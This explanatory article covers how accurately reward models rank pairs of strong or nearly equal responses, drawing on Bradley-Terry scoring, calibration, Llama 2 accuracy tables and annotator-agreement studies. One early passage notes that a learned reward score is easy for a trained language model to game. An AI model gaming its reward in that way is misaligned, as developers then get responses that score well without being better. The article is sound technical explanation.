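# How accurate reward models are when comparing two strong responses

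## What does it mean for a reward model to be accurate on a comparison?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models rely on these scores for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where no program can check the answer as it can for code or arithmetic. They collect judgments from people or from another AI model, then train the reward model to predict those judgments. Older papers often call it a "preference model".

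*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open training recipe, takes a raw language model through eight stages of training. Mathematics and code, where a checker can verify answers, come early. Training against a reward model on open-ended requests comes last, because a learned score is easy to game and the team wanted to limit the language model's exposure to it. The team also warns that the scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

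### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained and tested on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response somebody preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers held written conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two candidate responses and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. For a separate set on harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. They could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest mark, so neither the training data nor the test data included the pairs that people found hardest to separate.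 They counted the remaining comparisons as wins and losses of equal weight.

The winner of a pair is called "chosen" and the loser "rejected", but Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown with it. Both responses may be correct, or both may be wrong.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams by the results of their matches. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

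P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Only the difference between the scores, the score gap, enters the formula. Fitting the model means adjusting it until the labels in the data come out as probable as possible, or in other words until this loss is small on average over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

A few values give a feel for the scale.

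| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if A is the chosen response | Loss if B is the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A gap of 3 in the right direction costs almost nothing, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs about sixty times as much. Confidence pays only where the labels bear it out. Suppose 100 people judged the same pair and 73 of them preferred A. The total loss over their labels is then smallest at a gap of 1. With 55 of them on A's side the best gap is 0.2, and with an even split it is zero. (For readers who know chess ratings, a gap of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points.)

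Real datasets do not have 100 judgments per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranks language models by the same formula. The leaderboard had 1.7 million votes on 130 language models, which is more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward-model data, a response is typically compared with one other response, once, so the reward model has to estimate its score from features that it shares with other responses.

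Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about annotators behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher sum. The differences between those biases are assumed to follow a logistic distribution. The biases hardly matter when the two true utilities are far apart, but they determine the choice when the utilities are nearly equal.

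Only the gap between two scores matters, so a score means nothing by itself, and scores can be safely compared only between responses to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets. The chosen responses in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the rejected responses in another averaged 12.08. This doesn't imply that those rejected responses were better than the chosen ones, because the scores have no common zero across datasets.

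### Best-of-N and RLHF

Developers use the score in two main ways. The first is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 candidates when they collected data this way. In a separate test, their crowdworkers' ratings kept rising up to 64 candidates, the largest number they tried. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

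The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does change the language model, called the "policy". The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The optimizer also subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's output moves further from what a frozen copy of the policy from before training would have written.

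For best-of-N, a reward model only has to order the candidates correctly. Sun and colleagues note that any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same winner. In RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the optimizer balances the score against the penalty. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect as halving the penalty.

In both cases, though, the comparisons that decide the outcome tend to be between strong responses. A capable language model that writes 16 responses will usually produce several good ones, and the final choice is among those. Partway through RLHF, a policy has mostly stopped writing bad responses, so further improvement depends on distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones.

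### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of preference pairs not seen in training for which the model gives the chosen response the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy measures only agreement with the labels, so errors in the labels affect the accuracy figure too.

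Some benchmarks count a reward model as correct only if it scores the best response above every alternative in a larger set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one correct response with three incorrect ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a similar "best-of-N accuracy" alongside pairwise accuracy. A reward model that won each of three comparisons 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the correct response first only 73% of the time, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

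Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap. A chosen response that wins by 0.01 counts the same as one that wins by 10. Calibration takes the size into account. Under the definition for pairs in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), a model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives one response a 73% chance of winning, that response wins 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this by sorting held-out pairs by score gap and plotting accuracy against the Bradley-Terry curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very well. Those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied.

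For a perfectly calibrated model, the predicted preferences in the table above are also its accuracies. The model is right on 55% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, and on between 50% and 55% of pairs with smaller gaps. If it were right on 80% of its 0.2-gap pairs, it would not be calibrated, because its gaps would be much too small. A calibrated model would give those pairs a gap of about 1.4.

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. If a calibrated model's scores differ by 3 on half the pairs and by 0.2 on the other half, its accuracy is 75%. Without the easy half, the same model's accuracy drops to 55%. A calibrated model should be right only about half the time on pairs it scores as nearly equal, so accuracy near 50% on those pairs is not evidence of a defect.

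Good calibration doesn't show that a reward model can tell better responses from worse ones. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is right on half of them, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for comparing responses. A small gap between two scores may mean that the responses are equally good or that the model missed a difference, and only an outside judgment of the responses can settle which. In real reward models, calibration and accuracy do tend to go together. Thies and colleagues found that the two correlated strongly, though imperfectly, on *RewardBench 2*, with the weakest correlation for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in those areas because one small mistake can turn a good answer into a failure.

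### Close pairs and strong pairs

Discussions of hard comparisons often conflate close pairs with strong pairs. A pair is close if its two responses are similar in quality, even if both are bad. A pair is strong if both responses are of high quality, even if one is better than the other.

Suppose someone asks, "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk is firm?" Here are four possible responses, with invented scores.

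| | Response | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower it into boiling water, simmer for 11 minutes, then cool it in iced water so that it stops cooking and peels easily. | Excellent | 6.1 |
| B | Cover it with cold water, bring to the boil, put the lid on, turn off the heat, wait 12 minutes, then cool it in iced water. | Excellent | 5.9 |
| C | Boil it until it's done. | Mediocre | 0.5 |
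| D | Boil it for two minutes. | Wrong | 0.3 |

Responses A and B are both strong and close to each other. The gap between them is 0.2, which gives a predicted preference of 55%, and a cook who prefers the cold-water method is not making a mistake.

If B leaves out its last step, the iced water, it is still a good answer, and the yolk will be firm. But the egg will keep cooking in its own heat and be harder to peel, so A is better for a reason that is easy to state. If B's score falls to 5.1, the gap is 1 and the predicted preference for A is 73%. Both responses are still strong, but they are no longer close in quality.

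C and D are close but weak. One could argue that C is slightly better because it doesn't mislead, but neither tells the cook what to do. Their gap is again 0.2, and the prediction is again 55%. A and D are not close, and they are not both strong. Their gap is 5.8, and the prediction is above 99%. Pairs like this raise the average on an easy test.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it treats a strong pair and a weak pair the same if their score gaps are equal. If reward models do worse on strong pairs, there are at least two possible reasons. Strong pairs may be close in quality more often. Or good responses may be harder to judge even when the true difference is just as large, because they differ by a missing step rather than a glaring error. Bai and colleagues recognized both possibilities, and noted that two high-quality responses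 will tend to have more similar scores than two random ones. In practice, a test that selects for strong pairs usually selects for close ones too, and vice versa.

Pairwise accuracy does not separate them well, because every pair in the test must have a winner. Malik and colleagues built the "Ties" part of their benchmark to avoid this problem. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. By that standard, the gap between the scores for "red" and "green" should be small, as should the gap between A and B.

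Best-of-N and RLHF both tend to end up with only good responses to compare, such as A, B and the shortened B, after responses like C and D have been eliminated. Low accuracy on pairs of these good responses does not show whether the reward score is still useful. People may themselves split almost evenly between A and B, which limits the accuracy any model could reach, and a wrong pick between those two does the cook no harm. The score is still useful if it reliably ranks the shortened B below the other two.

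## How far does accuracy fall when the two responses are close or both strong?

On pairs that annotators rate as nearly equal, reward models do only slightly better than guessing. In Meta's 2023 tests, they were about 55% accurate on these pairs, compared with 81% to 94% on pairs with a clear winner. It is harder to say how much accuracy falls just because both responses are good, since the studies that compare strong responses with weak ones also vary how close the responses are.

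### Pairs that annotators rate as close

The clearest figures come from the team at Meta that built Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and chose one. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected over a million comparisons this way and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness and safety comparisons.

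| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

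Accuracy falls at every step in every row. For a calibrated Bradley-Terry model, an accuracy of 54.7% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2, the same as between the two excellent egg recipes in the previous section. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. With equal numbers of pairs in the four categories, the safety model would have scored 72.9% on safety data. It scored 64.5%, so the test set must have leaned towards close pairs.

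The last row is informative because the safety model was poorly suited to helpfulness data. Switching to the helpfulness model raised accuracy by 16 points on the clearest pairs but by only 2.5 points on the closest ones, where the annotators were unsure. There may have been little to learn from the labels on those pairs.

Meta's breakdown sorts pairs by how close the two responses are, not by how strong they are. An annotator gives the same rating to two harmful answers that seem about equally bad as to two excellent answers that seem about equally good. In the safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and both were safe in 47%. Meta's loss function may also have made accuracy fall more steeply as responses got closer. It penalized the model for not leaving a larger score gap on pairs with stronger ratings, and Meta found that this helped the helpfulness model mainly on pairs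 that were easy to separate.

These accuracy levels are out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs. Their best model, which also used pairs with corrected labels, scored 79.8% on a benchmark of human preferences, while no earlier open reward model in their main comparison scored above 64.2%. But 79.8% is an average over clear and close pairs, so it doesn't show whether the newer model improved on the close ones.

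### How well do ratings measure closeness?

A rating of "slightly better" is one person's impression and only a rough guide to the size of a difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks such ratings in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset from Nvidia. It leaves out one annotator at a time, keeps the cases where all the others chose the same response, and tests whether the missing annotator is more likely to agree with them when their ratings are stronger.

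The results support using the ratings as a signal of strength. They don't show that the steps on the scale are equal or that a rating can serve as a probability. They also can't distinguish a big difference in quality from a small one that people judge consistently.

The same label can also mean different things to different annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated pairs from −3 to +3, with no zero option. The final ratings clustered near −2 and +2 for general, scientific and coding prompts, but near zero for multilingual prompts, which a different company's annotators rated. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, one company's "slightly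 better" could be another's "better", and accuracy on "slightly better" pairs would not be comparable between datasets.

*ResponseRank* (2025) offers indirect evidence that these ratings are noisy. It trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with stronger preferences. Measuring strength by the agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Measuring it by each annotator's own choice between "clear" and "slight" raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The paper attributes the smaller gain to noise in the self-reports and a shortage of suitable pairs with different ratings.

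Many datasets leave out the closest pairs, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it discarded comparisons in which annotators marked the weakest preference. For each pair, Wang and colleagues average the three annotations that agree most and round the result. They keep pairs that round to zero in the public dataset but do not train their reward models on them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want a chatbot to use its memory of them, goes further and excludes every "slightly better" pair from its tests of models. When some participants judged the same pairs again in a second session, they chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases (59%) where their first preference was slight and 34 of 46 (74%) where it was strong. With so few repeats, that difference could be chance. Accuracy on the remaining pairs cannot show how well a model would do on the closer ones that were excluded.

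### Pairs that the reward model scores as close

Researchers can also sort pairs by the gap between the reward model's own scores, which requires no ratings of strength. In Anthropic's 2022 calibration plot, described in the previous section, accuracy falls gradually towards 50% as this gap shrinks, at about the rate the scores predict. However, the plot combines good and bad responses, so it shows how accuracy varies with closeness in score but not with the strength of the responses.

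*WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, such as corrections or expressions of satisfaction. The models score responses from 1 to 4. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, a public test set, the smaller model was right on 77.0% of pairs and the larger one on 78.4%. Accuracy rose to 87% on the roughly half of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2.

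That implies an accuracy of roughly 67% to 70% on the closer half. This is a clear drop, but still well above guessing. (A gap of 0.2 on this scale is not comparable with a gap of 0.2 from a Bradley-Terry model.)

This approach is weak because it uses the reward model's own scores to determine which pairs are close. If the model badly overrates a poor response, the pair is counted as easy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that this happens. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model made 433 errors on the original RewardBench test set, scoring the wrong response higher by an average of 3.8 and in some cases by as much as 20. A gap of 3.8 means the model gave the wrong response a 98% probability of being better, so many of these errors were far from ties.

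A second model, trained on graded ratings instead of simple choices, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. Some of the improvement in the gap may only be a change of units, because its training includes a penalty that stops the model's scale from growing.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested its reward models on pairs from the same data collection it used for training, whereas *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a Bradley-Terry model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A small score gap on familiar data is a good sign that the pair is hard, but a large gap is weaker evidence that a pair is easy if the model hasn't been trained on similar data.

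### When both responses are strong

Anthropic's researchers also measured accuracy on only the test comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

This test mixes strength with closeness, because high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores. It is also somewhat circular, since the same reward model both picks the "strong" responses and compares them. A poor response that the model overrates will pass the filter, and the model is then likely to get that comparison wrong. The share of such mistakes may grow as the threshold rises.

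The same project also grouped helpfulness comparisons by the source of the responses, which avoids the circularity. A single reward model, trained on data from all three sources, was right on 74% of test pairs from a language model that had not yet learned from human preferences, 70% of pairs from best-of-N sampling, and 67% of pairs from RLHF-trained policies that the team updated about once a week.

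The responses did get better from set to set, at least by that reward model's scores, and the researchers concluded that better responses were harder to tell apart. The drop of 7 points is much smaller than the drops in Meta's table, but they are not directly comparable, because each of Anthropic's sets mixes clear and close pairs and leaves out those with the weakest preferences. Strength is again not the only difference between the sets. The better policies may have written responses that were closer to each other, and they supplied only 22,000 comparisons, against 44,000 and 52,000 for the other two sets. To isolate strength, a researcher would need weak pairs and strong pairs with the same difference in quality, which neither test has.

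The largest reported drop comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They didn't test an ordinary reward model. Their scores come from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model (GPT-4.1) writes for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

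The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, either Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had little training as an assistant, or Qwen3-8B, its stronger, fully trained counterpart. When GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers to general prompts, it preferred the weaker model's only about 5% of the time. GPT-4.1 also served as the reference judge, choosing the better response in each pair. Before any refinement, the rubrics agreed with its choice on 66.2% of the weaker model's pairs and 40.3% of the stronger model's.

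The 40.3% accuracy isn't necessarily worse than chance, because Zhang and colleagues count every tie as an error, and rubric scores often tie. The reference judge had to answer "1" or "2", so a tie could never match its choice. In one example, two answers to a medical question about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye each score 18 out of 20. Both name the right diagnosis, call it an emergency and explain the symptoms, and both omit a disclaimer, but only one mentions that the patient needs an urgent scan.

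A scorer that tied on every pair would get zero under this rule, but 50% under the more common rule, which counts a tie as half correct. The rubrics were better than guessing on the strong pairs if they tied on more than about 19% of them.

Ties could account for the whole drop. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rubrics were right on 75% of the pairs they separated, whichever model wrote them, and that 12% of the weaker model's pairs and 46% of the stronger model's pairs were tied. These rates would produce the published figures. Counting each tie as half correct would instead give accuracies of 72% and 63%, a drop of 9 points rather than 26.

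The ties are still a failing when one response is better, as in the medical example. But a rubric that can't separate two strong responses is less harmful than one that consistently picks the worse one, and the 40.3% figure is not evidence of consistently wrong picks.

This test also mixes strength with closeness. A fully trained model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other more than a base model's do, so the stronger model's pairs were probably closer as well as better. When two answers are nearly equal and the judge has to pick one, the choice is partly arbitrary, which would lower any scoring method's agreement with the judge.

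### Answers from one model, and answers that are equally correct

Ties are also common when a language model gives each response a numerical grade. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a small trial with 24 prompts and four answers to each, all from the same model. A cheap judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge's across all the answers, but only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt.

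The higher figure includes credit for recognizing, for example, that answers to an easy question are generally better than answers to a hard one, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. The cheap judge's tie rate was 69.4%. The exact numbers mean little with 24 prompts, but a separate test with a better judge, GPT-5-mini, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.54. These comparisons concern how close answers to the same prompt are, but they don't group the answers by strength.

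Each item in *RMGAP* has four responses matched for correctness that differ only in style, so a reward model can't succeed by spotting a factual error. The best of 24 reward models was right on 69.97% of pairs. All types of model struggled with reasoning tasks. The paper's explanation is that a mathematical derivation or an explanation of code leaves little room for differences in style, which would make the responses harder to tell apart.

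### A reward model that did as well on near-identical responses

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that reward model accuracy was no lower when the two responses were close. The researchers drew 150 pairs from six preference datasets and asked three annotators to sort them. The annotators classed 26 pairs as "indistinguishable", meaning that the responses were paraphrases of each other, and the other 124 as distinguishable. They also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimates with the predictions of a reward model that was popular at the time.

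The correlation between the two was 0.640 on distinguishable pairs and 0.631 on indistinguishable ones. But the average error in the predicted share was smaller on indistinguishable pairs (0.176) than on distinguishable ones (0.244).

This doesn't contradict Meta's table, because Padmakumar and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted the split of opinion, not whether it picked the winner. If 52% of people prefer response A and the model predicts 48%, the error is only 0.04, but pairwise accuracy counts the pair as wrong. If 90% prefer A and the model predicts 60%, pairwise accuracy counts the pair as right, but the error is 0.30. On paraphrases, a model can achieve a low error by giving both responses nearly the same score, as it should.

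The equal correlations are harder to explain away, since a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no correlation with people's preferences. But with only 26 pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.631 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The study also tested closeness only in the form of paraphrase, regardless of the responses' quality, so it isn't direct evidence about strong pairs.

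Among the same 150 pairs, the reward model did much worse when several different answers could be correct than when the prompt had a single correct answer. Its correlation with the annotators' estimates was 0.802 for single-answer prompts and 0.572 for the others, and its average error rose from 0.163 to 0.263. Two good recipes for boiling an egg belong to the group with several correct answers, since they are not paraphrases and people can reasonably differ over which they prefer.

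## How often do people agree about which of two good responses is better?

When OpenAI researchers compared pairs of summaries from the same trained language model in 2020, two researchers chose the same summary about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Later studies rarely report agreement separately for pairs of good responses, but the few that come close to doing so also found low agreement. Many reward models are trained and tested on human choices, so disagreement between people limits how accurate any reward model can be.

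### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Whether a rate is high depends on how often they would agree by chance. Two people guessing between two responses agree half the time, and usually less often if they can also call a tie.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

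Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to pairs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score drastically when nearly all the answers are the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a user's stored preferences should shape an answer, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because two annotators with those acceptance rates would also agree 99.5% of the time by chance.

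Datasets with graded preferences often report weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, the formula is

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators rate four pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better).

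| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

They pick opposite winners on both close pairs, so they agree on the winner half the time, and ordinary kappa for the choice of winner is 0. But the squared differences between their ratings average only 2, compared with 10 when every rating in one column is matched with every rating in the other. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, which researchers usually call strong agreement. So weighted kappa can be high even when there is no agreement on close pairs.

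### Agreement in the main preference datasets

The 65% figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. They took unusual care over the labels. They trained labelers on a shared set of comparisons, kept only the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered questions in a chat room. The paper's agreement rates leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

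Across the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72%. The range was wide.

| Who was compared | Hardest comparisons | Easiest comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | about 65% (least proficient labelers) | about 85% (most proficient labelers) |
| Researchers with each other | about 65% | about 80% |

In the hardest comparisons, both summaries came from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the easiest, one summary came from a model without that training and the other was written by a person. The first row reflects both the skill of the labelers and the difficulty of the pairs. The second row is more informative because all the judges were researchers, and agreement still fell by 15 points.

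The summaries in the hardest pairs were probably good as well as close in quality. People preferred the summaries of even the smaller final policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. However, the researchers generated the summaries for these pairs with a setting that makes a model's output more random, so some may have been worse than the policy's usual output.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers as poor, at about 63%. The team had chosen crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversation instead of testing their judgments, and didn't expect them to check facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

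The 63% comes from about 320 test pairs, so sampling error alone could move it by 5 points either way. The researchers also suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But the sample excluded the weakest preferences.

Agreement appears much higher in Nvidia's datasets, mainly because of filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people rate each pair, using the same scale and much the same filtering as HelpSteer3. Weighted kappa for the raw ratings was 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and removing the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Then removing the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged out to zero raised it to 0.878.

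Keeping only the most similar ratings will raise agreement. If five people rate a pair +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps the first three and drops the two that favored the other response. The later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. But they measured it after removing outlying ratings and pairs with high disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how often two annotators picked at random would agree.

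### Order effects in slight preferences

The order of the responses may also influence close choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, so they favored the second in 56% of slight preferences, but in only 52% of stronger ones.

The team suggests that stronger language models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators may favor the response they read last. If stronger models were more often in second place, strong preferences should lean towards the second response at least as much as slight ones do, so the pattern is weak evidence that annotators favor what they read last. The effect isn't universal. Average preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference were close to zero, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the two responses, found no significant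 bias towards either position.

Slight preferences are not all noise, though, because side-by-side comparison can detect differences that a five-point rating misses. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, annotators comparing them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

### Does agreement fall when both responses are good?

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, mostly in computer science, ranked long research reports from six AI systems, with two experts judging each comparison. Experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems and 73.1% of comparisons between the best system and the worst.

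The experts could call ties, and a tie from one expert against a preference from the other counted as disagreement, so 55.3% agreement is further above chance than it would be in a forced choice, where chance is 50%. The study also averaged only about 40 comparisons per pair of systems, so a gap of 18 points is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) report a larger test, on synthetic speech, in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. They used a dataset in which panels of 15 listeners chose between recordings from four commercial systems, all free of obvious flaws. They split each panel at random and compared the majority choices of the two halves. The halves agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 81% on an older dataset full of audible defects.

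Taking the majority view of seven or eight people should cancel out much individual carelessness, so 53% implies that listeners were close to evenly split. If the split had been the same for every pair, it would have been about 56 to 44. As with text, the clean recordings were probably closer to each other in quality, as well as better. The older dataset covers 187 systems of very uneven quality, so many of its pairs had an obvious winner.

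### The label ceiling

Suppose a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, and the test label comes from one person chosen at random. A reward model does best by picking the more popular response, so its expected accuracy is at most max(p, 1 − p), called the label ceiling. The probability that two annotators agree is p² + (1 − p)², since they can both choose A or both choose B.

| Share preferring A | Label ceiling | Agreement between two annotators |
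|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

A reward model can predict people's choices better than another person could, because an ideal model always picks the response most people prefer, while an individual annotator sometimes picks the other one. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is therefore at least the rate at which annotators agree.

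Test sets report one agreement rate for many pairs, and that rate doesn't determine the ceiling exactly. Write c for the larger share on a given pair, so that c is also the ceiling for that pair. The agreement rate is then a = c² + (1 − c)², and solving for c gives

c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If every pair had the same split, an agreement rate of 73% would put the ceiling at 84%. The ceiling is lower when splits vary between pairs, because the square-root curve flattens as agreement rises. Pairs with above-average agreement therefore raise the average ceiling less than pairs with below-average agreement lower it.

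The best possible model's accuracy cannot be lower than the rate at which two annotators agree. If a share c of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, and two annotators agree on that pair with probability a, then c − a = (2c − 1)(1 − c), which is never negative because c is at least one half. Accuracy and agreement are equal when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. For example, if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, two annotators agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of pairs, and the best possible model is also right 73% of the time.

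An agreement rate of 73% therefore means the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. For the hardest summaries, where researchers agreed about 65% of the time, the range is 65% to 77%. A reward model with 70% accuracy on such pairs might be close to the ceiling or several points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

The formula assumes that both annotators come from the same pool as the person who supplied the test label. Anthropic's 63% doesn't meet this assumption, because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If all crowdworkers applied one standard and all researchers another, the two groups could agree only 63% of the time even if a reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices perfectly.

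The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on Llama 2's close pairs is unknown. Meta reported that its annotators agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, but published no breakdown. The helpfulness model's accuracy of about 55% on the closest pairs could be the best possible. If opinion were split in the same proportion on each of those pairs, that would require two annotators to agree only 50.4% of the time. If they agreed much more often than that, the model was missing differences that people could see.

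Some published ceilings are too high because they compare each person's vote with a majority that includes that vote. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs, gives a ceiling of 74.1%, which is the average share of a five-person panel that voted with the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69% by this measure, although nobody could predict their tosses more than half the time. If every pair had the same underlying split, a score of 74.1% would correspond to a true ceiling of about 69%.

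### Carelessness, indifference and taste

Two people can disagree because one missed a factual error, because neither has a preference, or because one likes short responses and the other likes long ones. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again helps separate them, because someone with a stable taste should make the same choice, while someone who was careless or indifferent may well change it.

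For this reason, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking people the same question more than once. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, then answered differently months later. It also describes an intermediate case where people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Such a preference still carries some information, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

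*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten participants three days after their first session, and they chose the same side in only 68% of cases overall. They were judging answers to their own questions from strong models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. Some who changed may only have moved to "about the same", which was an option. Even so, individuals were inconsistent enough that stable differences in taste can't fully explain why people disagree with each other.

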